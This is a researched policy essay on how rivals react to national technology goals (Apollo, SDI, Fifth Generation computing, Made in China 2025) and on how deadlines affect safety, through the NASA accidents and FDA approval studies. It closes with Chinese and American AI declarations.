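Kennedy set out to beat the Soviets to the Moon without knowing whether they planned to go there. According to The Space Review, the CIA told his advisers in 1961 that it did not know. The Soviets had no landing program at the time. In June 1960 they had approved a series of heavy rockets, one of which became the N-1, with vague plans to use them for military satellites, a large space station and perhaps a flight to Mars.

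Kennedy's speech of May 25, 1961, changed almost nothing in Moscow. Soviet newspapers barely reported it. The Soviets usually launched in secret and made speeches afterward, so a speech about a flight several years away did not look like much of a commitment. They were also ahead in space. Siddiqi (2004), in *A secret uncovered*, concludes that neither Sergei Korolev, the leading rocket designer, nor the officials who oversaw him recognized how serious the Americans were.

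Reports of NASA's work on the Saturn rocket led the Soviets to reconsider their response to Kennedy, one of Korolev's deputies later said. By April 1963, when a Soviet scientific council met to discuss that response, NASA had flown its Saturn I four times. In June Korolev asked Khrushchev to back a Moon landing and, as Khrushchev's son Sergei remembered it, put the cost at 10 to 12 billion rubles over about as many years. Khrushchev said he would think about it. His government was importing grain after poor harvests, and the military, which paid for the rockets, wanted missiles. In 1964 Korolev's bureau got 23 million of the 45 million rubles it had requested for the N-1, and work on the rocket stopped.

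In late May 1964 a Saturn I put a dummy Apollo spacecraft into orbit. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, no earlier American step had alarmed Soviet managers as much. Korolev met Khrushchev on July 17 and won his approval. On August 3, three years and two months after Kennedy's speech, the party and the government issued a secret decree calling for cosmonauts to land on the Moon in 1967 or 1968.

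Siddiqi thinks that Apollo's well-known target influenced those dates. The dates also suited the revolution's fiftieth anniversary in 1967, which American leaders had guessed in 1961 would matter to Moscow. In a draft letter of May 1964, Korolev warned Leonid Brezhnev, then the party official in charge of space, that the Americans might hurry and land in the anniversary year.

The program never had the money for such a schedule. The decree budgeted about 1.2 billion rubles for all lunar work from 1965 to 1970, roughly a tenth of the estimate Korolev had given Khrushchev a year earlier, though that estimate covered a longer period. In *Challenge to Apollo*, NASA's history of the Soviet effort, Siddiqi points out that designers had good reason to understate their costs when support was lukewarm. By the start of 1973 the landing program had cost 2.4 billion rubles. Siddiqi puts its peak spending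 at about $1.5 billion, half of Apollo's. Vasily Mishin, who took over after Korolev died in 1966, said later that the program had lacked the funds and factories to meet the official dates. In November 1967 the government nevertheless told a competing designer to plan a second landing program.

Managers also saved time and money by not building a stand to test the N-1's first stage, which had 30 engines. All four launches failed between 1969 and 1972, the second of them 17 days before Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. The government canceled the project in 1974.

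Without Apollo, the Soviets would probably not have tried to land anyone on the Moon in the 1960s. They would have built some version of the N-1, but Korolev had been more interested in Mars, and in early 1964 the rocket still had no approved mission. Apollo drew them into a race, mainly through what NASA launched. Kennedy was only partly responsible for the pace of those launches, because the United States had started work on the Saturn I in 1958.

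### The offer to go together

Less than two weeks after his speech, Kennedy suggested to Khrushchev in Vienna that the two countries go to the Moon together. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025).

On September 20, 1963, Kennedy made the offer publicly at the United Nations. By then he had some reason to think the Soviets were not racing. In July the British astronomer Bernard Lovell, back from a tour of Soviet space facilities, had told NASA that the Soviets had rejected a crewed landing, at least for the time being. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy to choose between competing in earnest and cooperating. *The Partnership*, a history of joint American and Soviet spaceflight, quotes his memo: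 "If we cooperate, the pressure comes off". Kennedy was also trying to improve relations with Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. According to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, one of his speechwriters wanted a dramatic proposal and put the idea into a draft without much thought.

Kennedy's proposal for a joint landing angered Apollo's supporters in Congress. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on crewed spaceflight, wrote to ask whether Kennedy was abandoning the national goal. A House appropriations subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion. The Digital Public Library of America's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* recounts that in December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. This is fairly good evidence that a public promise can restrict the leader who made it. Vannevar Bush had told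 Webb that Kennedy could drop the dates without embarrassment, but Kennedy met resistance even when he kept the goal and only proposed sharing it.

The Soviet government never formally answered Kennedy's offer of a joint lunar mission. On November 1 Khrushchev told reporters that he was giving it due attention, while his military opposed it because a joint mission would expose missile secrets. His son Sergei said in 1997 that Khrushchev had decided that month to accept (Sietzen, 1997, *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer*). No published document confirms this, and even if it is true, Khrushchev would still have had to overcome his generals' opposition.

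Kennedy, who had wanted a joint mission, died on November 22. Johnson was less interested, and Khrushchev had no personal relationship with him. On April 30, 1964, NASA (1964) told Johnson that the Soviets had not responded. Three months later, the Soviets committed to their own landing. Khrushchev had warmed to a shared mission largely because a separate one looked expensive. Korolev's much lower cost estimate therefore probably weakened the case for cooperation, as well as strengthening the case for racing.

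### Reagan's missile-defense speech

On March 23, 1983, Reagan asked American scientists to develop defenses that would make nuclear missiles useless. He gave no date or testable result, so the speech was a declaration rather than a public deadline. The speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Admirers later argued that SDI pushed the Soviet Union into a technological contest it could not afford, and so helped end the Cold War.

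Most histories of SDI have relied on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* instead uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defense industry. One official's papers can't show everything the leaders thought, but Kataev's include program lists, schedules and notes from the time.

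The Soviet government denounced Reagan's speech at once, but its planning hardly changed. The commission that coordinated the arms industry had about 20 meetings on its agenda for the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with his proposal. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

The Soviets moved faster when they saw a weapon tested in flight. In November 1984, two weeks after the second American test of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter plane, they approved one of their own. Podvig considers this a direct response, but the American missile was not part of SDI.

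The Soviet Union's main answer to SDI came in July 1985, more than two years after Reagan's speech. The government approved two large research programs, one for ground-based missile defenses and one for weapons in space. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered defense like the one Reagan had described. The programs looked like a copy of SDI, but most of their projects already existed. The space program even included the Mir space station and Buran, the Soviet space shuttle. Podvig thinks that the arms industry bundled the projects together to secure its funding, and that the new commitments were too small to strain the Soviet economy measurably.

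One project that did speed up was Skif, a spacecraft begun in 1976 to attack satellites with a laser. The laser was not ready in 1985, so officials ordered a mock-up for launch in 1986. The mock-up was not ready until 1987, and by then the leadership wanted an arms agreement and canceled most of the experiments on board. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit that May, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

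By then the Soviets had found a cheaper answer. Planners proposed engines that burn out sooner, missiles that spin so that a laser can't heat one spot for long, new decoys, and weapons to destroy the defending satellites. One study looked at fitting the largest Soviet missile with eight separate second stages, so that defenders would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one. The Soviets deployed very little of this, but because they knew they could, they stopped insisting on limits to SDI in late 1987 and signed a treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles.

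The speech probably harmed negotiations more than it harmed the Soviet budget. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviets offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit missile defense. The Soviet response also outlasted the threat. The Soviets tested a gliding warhead designed to evade defenses in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a later American system.

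### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year computer project to foreign delegations at a conference in Tokyo. Engineers usually counted four generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to microchips. The project aimed to build a fifth, which would use many processors at once to reason from stored facts and which people could speak to in ordinary language.

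Unlike the Soviets in 1961, other governments took this announcement seriously before Japan had built anything. Japanese companies had just taken large shares of the markets for cars and memory chips, so a plan to lead in computers was easy to believe. According to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the delegations concluded from the conference that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organize industrial research and could become the world leader in computing.

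The responses came within about two and a half years. *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists three: Britain's Alvey program, the European Community's ESPRIT, and MCC, a research consortium of American companies. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a fourth, the Strategic Computing Initiative, in 1983. In *The Next Generation Computer*, Donahue describes it as following Japan's lead.

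| Program | Started | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
| MCC (US companies) | 1982 | Shared research funded by its members |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million over five years |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units over five years |

Japan spent about $400 million, so its rivals together spent several times as much in response as it spent on the project.

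None of the rival states simply copied Japan's goal. DARPA wanted a driverless vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run naval battles. Europe mostly copied the way Japan organized its program, paying companies and universities to do early research together. In 1984 Congress changed the law to reduce antitrust risk for research consortia such as MCC.

Some of this would have happened anyway. The European commissioner for industry had begun talks with the region's largest electronics companies around 1980, before the Tokyo conference. DARPA had funded AI since the 1960s, and its computing managers seem to have already wanted a larger program. But Japan's plan gave them an argument that politicians understood. The report that credits the project with inspiring ESPRIT and Alvey was part of the project's final evaluation, so its writers had some reason to play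 up the project's influence.

The project missed many of its goals, and Japan's computer industry did not want the technology, according to a June 1992 news story reproduced by San José State University. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers needed special machines for logical reasoning.

DARPA's program also fell well short of its goals. The West had hurried to match a threat that never arrived, and Ó hÉigeartaigh fears the same mistake with AI. The mistake did relatively little harm here, because the money funded useful research and nobody was building anything dangerous. A similar mistake about weapons could do much more harm.

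### Made in China 2025

In May 2015 the Chinese government published a plan to upgrade ten industries, including robots, aircraft, computer chips and electric cars. It called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 percent of core parts and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. A technical roadmap later that year added targets for Chinese companies' market shares in individual products. These were public deadlines with numbers that foreign officials could check.

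Foreign analysts quickly assessed which countries China's industrial plan threatened. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* describes a 2016 map by MERICS, a German research institute, that showed South Korea, Japan and Germany among the most threatened manufacturing countries. Chinese publicity helped spread the alarm. At one point the main party newspaper discussed the plan six days a week on average, according to The Wire China.

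The Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Chinese technology policy in August 2017. Its March 2018 report cited the Made in China 2025 plan as evidence that China meant to replace foreign companies, and accused China of forcing those companies to hand over technology. The first tariff list covered imports worth about $50 billion a year and targeted industries that the plan favored. The tariffs began that July, about three years after China published its goals.

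The plan was only one cause of the trade war. Donald Trump had promised tariffs on China during his 2016 campaign, and later lists covered furniture, handbags and other goods unrelated to advanced technology. The published targets had more influence on which industries the United States singled out. Without them, American officials could have shown that China was subsidizing its companies, but they would have had more difficulty proving how much of the market China wanted.

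Beijing responded by dropping the name "Made in China 2025." In 2018 officials told state media to play it down, and in 2019 the premier left it out of his annual report for the first time. The spending continued, including a second national fund for computer chips worth about $29 billion. According to *Made in China 2025* (Mischer, 2025), the government has since widened its goals to include technological self-reliance. It also kept its publicly announced 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. But dropping a slogan makes a policy harder for outsiders to follow, which is a drawback if rivals would be calmer with better information.

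Recent assessments agree that China made large gains, but they differ on how to score them.

| Assessment | Finding |
|---|---|
| South China Morning Post's *Made in China 2025* | Compiled more than 260 goals and found most of them met. The misses include advanced chipmaking equipment, long-haul passenger jets and satellite internet |
| European Chamber of Commerce in China, reported by NBC Connecticut | China missed several key targets, and the plan encouraged unhealthy competition between companies |
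| Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* | Substantial progress in reducing dependence on imports |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) | China met or exceeded many targets and missed others, but in most cases still made significant gains |

A count of goals gives equal weight to a minor ship component and the machines that make advanced chips. China became the leading producer of electric cars, but by 2025 it still made well under half of the chips it used, against a target of 70 percent. The United States and its allies also tried hardest to block China in chips, with export controls from 2022. The controls may have caused part of the shortfall, although they also gave Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Some of the successes might have come without the plan, because China was already subsidizing electric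 cars before 2015.

China's rivals eventually copied its approach as well as blocking it. Germany proposed its own industrial strategy in 2019, and in 2022 the United States approved about $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. China's planners had borrowed from a German program, Industrie 4.0.

### What set rivals off

| Goal | Time to the main response | What rivals did | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
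| Apollo, 1961 | Over 3 years | Ignored it, then copied it | American launches |
| Missile defense, 1983 | Over 2 years | Protested, began to copy it, then planned cheap countermeasures | The funded program |
| Fifth Generation, 1981 | 1 to 2½ years | Copied the organization, with goals of their own | The announcement |
| Made in China 2025, 2015 | About 3 years | Blocked it with tariffs, then copied parts of it | Published targets, plus existing trade complaints |

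Governments took at least a year to respond, and usually two or three. Trump's reactor deadline ran for less than 14 months, so a rival could hardly have matched it before it expired, whereas a ten-year goal leaves plenty of time to respond.

Whether rivals believed an announcement depended largely on the announcer's record. Japan's recent successes made its research plan alarming, while by 1961 the Soviets had watched American rockets fail or lag for years. The same American announcement might have worried them much more in 1969. A country with a reputation for meeting its goals should therefore expect rivals to react more strongly when it announces new ones.

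In every case, the foreign goal helped people inside the rival country get something they already wanted. Korolev needed a mission for his rocket, Soviet weapons designers needed funding, DARPA wanted a bigger computing program, and American officials wanted grounds for tariffs. It is therefore hard to say what they would have achieved without the foreign goal. They would have made their requests anyway, but their governments might have refused, as Khrushchev did until 1964.

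Only Apollo led to a race in the strict sense, and even then the United States was the only one racing for the first three years. The Soviets could defeat missile defenses without building their own, and the United States could put tariffs on Chinese goods without beating China's targets. Race models in which every team chases the same prize leave out these cheaper responses.

These four cases are famous partly because rivals reacted, so rivals probably react to announcements less often than the cases suggest. For example, no government seems to have sped up a Mars program after President George H. W. Bush promised to put Americans on Mars by 2019.

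## What schedule pressure does to safety

A deadline can make a program less safe even without a rival. When managers must deliver a fixed result by a fixed date, they can still adjust spending, testing, and spare time in the schedule. Spending more is the safest choice, but it works slowly because it takes time to train inspectors or build a second test stand. So when work falls behind, managers tend to use up the spare time first and then shorten testing, which comes near the end.

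Suppose a program has 12 months, with eight for building, three for testing and one in reserve. If building takes ten months, only two are left for testing. Suppose the finished machine has a 10 percent chance of having a fatal flaw, and that three months of tests would catch 90 percent of such flaws but two months only 80 percent. The shorter tests double the risk of disaster, from 1 percent to 2 percent. But 98 times out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and managers may conclude that they never needed the third month. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for this habit of accepting departures from the rules because they have not yet caused harm.

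An accident near a deadline could be a coincidence, since large programs nearly always have some date approaching. To blame the schedule, investigators need to find a decision that the date changed and trace the accident to it. Even then, they look hardest at programs that had accidents, and might find the same shortcuts in hurried programs that had none. Statistical studies avoid this problem by comparing many pieces of work done under time pressure with similar work done without it.

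### Two accidents in 1967

On January 27, 1967, a fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch-pad rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo flight. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The fire raised the pressure inside the cabin, which held the inward-opening hatch shut.

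NASA's review board never identified what ignited the Apollo 1 fire. It blamed the oxygen, the flammable materials, vulnerable wiring and plumbing, and poor provision for escape. It did not name schedule pressure as a cause, though some of its findings suggest haste. The contractor delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers issued 623 more change orders after delivery. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his controllers that they had all been too eager about the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day.

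The most dangerous choice, though, was to use pure oxygen, and it probably had little to do with the schedule. NASA had used it throughout its two earlier crewed programs, Mercury and Gemini, without a fatal fire, and the rehearsal's planners had not classed the test as hazardous.

Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 on April 24, 1967, when the new Soviet spacecraft's main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve tangled. All three earlier attempts at an uncrewed test had gone badly. The first capsule went out of control in orbit, an escape rocket set fire to the second launcher on the pad, and the third capsule came back with a hole burned through its heat shield. Engineers later concluded that a second Soyuz, due to launch the day after Soyuz 1 with three men aboard, had the same parachute defect, so one more uncrewed flight would probably have exposed it.

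Officials' reasons for going ahead are less certain. Historians usually point to political pressure for a success in the revolution's anniversary year, after two years in which the Soviets had flown no cosmonauts and the Americans had flown ten Gemini crews. The Soviet inquiry was secret and dealt with the parachute, so evidence about motives comes mainly from diaries and memoirs. Some popular stories, such as one about officials ignoring a list of 203 faults, rest on disputed testimony.

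### How Apollo recovered

After the fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed most of the flammable material, protected the wiring, and replaced the pure oxygen on the pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. Apollo 7 carried the first crew in October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed nine months later.

Slack in the schedule made the redesign after the Apollo 1 fire possible. When the fire happened, NASA was planning a landing in late 1968, about a year before Kennedy's deadline. The lunar module was also late and the Saturn V had not yet flown, so part of the redesign took place while NASA would have been waiting anyway. If the public deadline had been 1967, NASA would have had to miss it or fly with far fewer changes.

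But the slack did not prevent the fire. NASA and its contractors were working to the agency's tighter internal dates, so the generous public deadline gave them no reason to slow down beforehand, though it did leave them time to recover afterward.

NASA kept taking risks to save time. Because the lunar module was late, Apollo 8 flew around the Moon in December 1968 without one. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew survived by using their lunar module as a lifeboat. The same explosion on the way to the Moon would almost certainly have killed the crew of Apollo 8.

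### Challenger and the flight rate

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber seal, or O-ring, in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Congress and the White House expected the shuttle to provide regular, affordable launches, so NASA was trying to fly more often rather than meet one major deadline. It projected 24 flights a year by 1990.

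The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system and that NASA probably could not have managed the 15 it planned for 1986. The agency had put off buying spare parts to save money, so technicians used parts from other shuttles for 45 of the roughly 300 that Challenger needed. Many contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. On January 6, 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious incident in which liquid oxygen drained from another shuttle less than five minutes before its scheduled liftoff.

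The pace also left too little time to learn from each flight. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring.

These findings show that the flight rate weakened the checks, but not quite that it caused the launch. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, opposed launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and their managers overruled them the night before. The top officials never heard about this, and the Challenger commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call between NASA and Thiokol, according to the commission's chapter on the "silent safety program". Investigators also checked a rumor that the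 White House wanted the shuttle in orbit for the State of the Union address, and found no outside pressure on the decision.

### Columbia and February 19, 2004

Of the four accidents, Columbia has the clearest link to a date. In 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule. To regain credibility with the White House and Congress, NASA planned to launch Node 2, the module that would complete the station's American core, on February 19, 2004. NASA had set this deadline itself, so it was not strictly a public one, but managers believed they could lose political support if they missed it.

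The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the launch date as realistic when NASA approved it. Technical problems then grounded the shuttles in the summer of 2002, but NASA kept the date, which left it ten missions to fly in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. To save time, managers cut some tests, ran more jobs in parallel, planned work over holidays and arranged for a third shift. By December 2002 they expected to be one or two months late, but NASA did not change the official target.

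In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required engineers to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier known loss of foam from that part of the tank this way, but this time managers only asked for a study. They set its due date after the next launch, then moved it past Columbia's flight too.

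Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, and foam hit its left wing 82 seconds later. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers declined to get them. The head of the mission management team called the earlier argument for flying despite foam losses "lousy" in an email, but most of her questions were about whether the strike would delay the next mission. Columbia broke apart on February 1 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

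The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the accident "not a random event" and traced it to the shuttle program's history and management. It concluded that the deadline influenced many decisions before the flight and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. But foam had come off that part of the tank on about one in ten of the flights with usable pictures, beginning in 1983, so the deadline can't explain why the foam fell or why NASA had long since stopped worrying about it. It does help to explain why nobody stopped the flights in the autumn of 2002.

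Node 2 flew in October 2007, more than three and a half years late, and the station program continued despite the delay. If NASA had accepted a delay of a month or two in 2002, it might have lost some goodwill in Congress, but it would have had more time to investigate the foam.

In 2004 President George W. Bush gave NASA a new deadline of 2010 to finish the station and retire the shuttles. Vaughan warned that schedule pressure persisted at NASA and that accidents tend to recur in such conditions, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Three years after the Columbia accident, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described how the agency delivered a redesigned fuel tank for launch before it had finished testing it.

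This time the date moved, and the last shuttle flew in July 2011. All 22 flights after the Columbia accident returned safely. This is encouraging but weak evidence that NASA had solved the problem, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug reviews provide better statistical evidence, because the agency has judged hundreds of drugs under similar rules. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return set target times for its reviews. The targets were six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing ones, and 12 months for the rest, later cut to 10. The agency had to meet these targets for 90% of drugs or risk losing the fees.

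*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared the later safety problems of drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those of drugs it approved at other times. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the comparison on 337 drugs from a longer period.

| Later problem | Odds ratio, 2008 study | Odds ratio, 2012 study |
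|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 3.3 | 1.5, which could be chance |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If 4 percent of other drugs later got a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.3 would mean that about 12 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline did.

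The deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell by a factor of nearly 12 by the eighth. There was no such peak before the law. Carpenter and his co-authors suspect that the harm comes from rushing the last stage of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks.

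Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the 2008 results in the same journal and pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged errors but said that the FDA's records had errors too, and he stood by his conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near deadlines (15 percent) later had severe safety problems, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably. Even before the correction, the plausible range for withdrawals ran from about 1.3 to 28.

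Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline. The 2012 study tried to rule this out by controlling for the disease, the drug's priority and how many drugs for the disease already existed. It also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the law, and got similar results. The link is probably real, but the ratios in the table are too uncertain to show how large it is.

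Reviewers seem to rush even when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approved almost 19 percent of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects. The pattern was stronger in years when regulators had more approvals left to finish in December. The study found no sign that these drugs were more novel, or that companies timed their applications to get a December decision. The United States and Europe had no annual quota for approvals, so officials were apparently trying to finish pending work before the year ended.

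Removing a public deadline would not remove all schedule pressure. Faster drug approval may also do more good than harm, since patients get useful drugs sooner. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed December reviews caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but could not measure how many lives the drugs saved.

The deadlines in the drug studies applied to the people checking a product, whereas a president's deadline usually applies to the people building it. The studies are therefore most relevant when a leader tells regulators to hurry, as Trump did with test reactors. They are less relevant to engineers, who can sometimes save time by spending more money on parallel work.

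### Competition without a date

In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how competition affects the quality of science. They studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database includes standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, along with the dates when the team collected its data and submitted the result.

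Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone solved its structure. The most promising proteins attracted more teams, who worked faster and produced worse structures. Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at research groups whose members had less to gain from publishing first. The link between importance and poor quality was weaker in those groups, which suggests that competition caused much of the link. They estimated that improving the poor structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank began in 1971.

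Teams had reason to hurry. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that a team whose rival published first got about a fifth fewer citations.

This supports the assumption in race models that competitors gain speed by taking less care. It doesn't show that announcing a goal has the same effect, because nobody had announced one, and the scientists were competing to advance their careers. A flawed protein structure is also much easier to correct than a flawed rocket. A fixed standard that outsiders can check may prevent some of the damage, as the public genome laboratories' accuracy limit seems to have done during their race with Celera.

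### What protected safety

An independent reviewer protects safety best when it is not under the deadline itself. In 2020 Trump wanted a COVID-19 vaccine before the November election. In October the FDA told companies that it wanted at least two months of safety data after the final dose for half of their trial participants. That made authorization before the election practically impossible, and Trump complained publicly. The FDA had performed worse when its fees depended on meeting review deadlines.

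People who raise safety concerns need the power to stop work as well as independence. Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch but had no power to block it, and Columbia's engineers could only ask for pictures, not order them. Artemis's safety panel can also only advise, though NASA eventually added a test flight after the panel's warnings. Apollo recovered without an independent inquiry. Webb persuaded President Johnson to let NASA run the investigation of the fire, and most members of the review board worked for the agency. They still produced a harsh report, perhaps because three deaths and hearings in Congress had made it impossible to carry on as before.

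Slack probably matters most when a program discovers a problem before anyone dies, because a manager with a year to spare can investigate it without missing the deadline. The Columbia board considered deadlines useful for managing a program, but recommended that NASA regularly check whether each one was adding risk and whether that risk was acceptable. Acting on those checks is harder when a president set the deadline, because the people who find the risk usually can't move the date.

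Cohen and colleagues suggest that, without changing deadlines, regulators could take a second look at drugs approved in a busy period before companies start selling them. A similar rule for technology programs would let a leader celebrate the result on time but require a full review before anyone used the technology more widely. For the Energy Department's test reactors, the NRC could provide that review when companies apply for commercial licenses.

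## What national AI declarations commit governments to

China and the United States have both made it a national goal to lead the world in AI. None of their main declarations sets a deadline for a specific AI capability, as Kennedy's speech did for landing on the Moon. Most of their dates apply to industry revenue, adoption or paperwork, while companies have set the dates for what AI will be able to do.

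| Declaration | Date | Result an outsider could check | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI development plan, July 2017 | 2020, 2025 and 2030 | Size of the industry | No total |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | None | None of its own |
| China's "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | Adoption rates, loosely defined | No total |
| US Genesis Mission, November 2025 | 270 days for a first platform, ten years for the main goal | The platform | Mostly existing budgets |
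| US "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | 60 days | A proposed legal definition | None |
| US Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | None | None | None announced |

### China's three steps

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its AI plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) is a full translation. The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Because those goals are hard to check, it also set a target size for the AI industry for each of those years.

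| Year | Target for the core AI industry | Target including related industries | Estimated core industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan | 151 billion to about 300 billion yuan |
| 2025 | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan | Over 1.2 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan | |

The plan came with no budget. The State Council told officials to use existing funds and attract private capital, with the market playing the dominant role.

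The industry ministry set more technical goals that December in a three-year action plan, which DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018) translates. By 2020, for example, software was to recognize spoken Chinese with an average accuracy of 96 percent in a range of settings. This is the closest either government has come to a public deadline for an AI capability, although a ministry set it. The target was also fairly easy, since three Chinese companies had each announced 97 percent accuracy in late 2016, though probably in quieter conditions than the ministry had in mind.

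China met its 2020 target for the core AI industry, but estimates differ on the margin. The consultancy iResearch estimated the core industry at 151 billion yuan that year, while a government research institute estimated it at about 300 billion. iResearch also estimated the related industries at about 570 billion yuan, well short of the plan's target of one trillion.

The ministry later reported that the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan in 2021, four years early. In January 2026 it put the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, above the 2030 target. Meeting that target five years early mostly shows that it was loose, or that officials had widened the definition of the industry.

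It is harder to judge whether China met the technical steps. The State Council already considered China a world leader in speech and image recognition when it wrote the plan, so the 2020 step required little further progress in those fields. China also has a good claim to have met the 2025 step. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a freely downloadable reasoning model that came close to the best American one.

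China's 2017 AI plan probably did not produce DeepSeek's model. In the plan, the State Council directed research toward areas such as "swarm intelligence" and "cross-medium intelligence". Large language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published a month before the plan came out. A Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek. The plan probably helped more by training people. The education ministry approved AI degrees at 35 universities in 2019, and several hundred more universities followed.

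### A target for adoption

The 2025 policy from China's State Council, translated in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. It calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats the policy as a continuation of the 2017 plan.

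The policy doesn't specify what the 70 percent is a share of. If it means people who use generative AI, the target looks easy. China's official internet survey counted 249 million users in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025, about 37 percent of the population, and one more doubling by 2027 would meet the target. If it means companies that rely on AI agents for a large part of their work, the target is much harder. Officials can narrow the goal by choosing the easier reading at the deadline.

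### American declarations

In January 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" without naming a specific AI capability. The plan was published on July 23, almost on time, and lists more than 90 federal actions, from building data centers to exporting American AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan mainly as a call to remove regulations that hold back American leadership.

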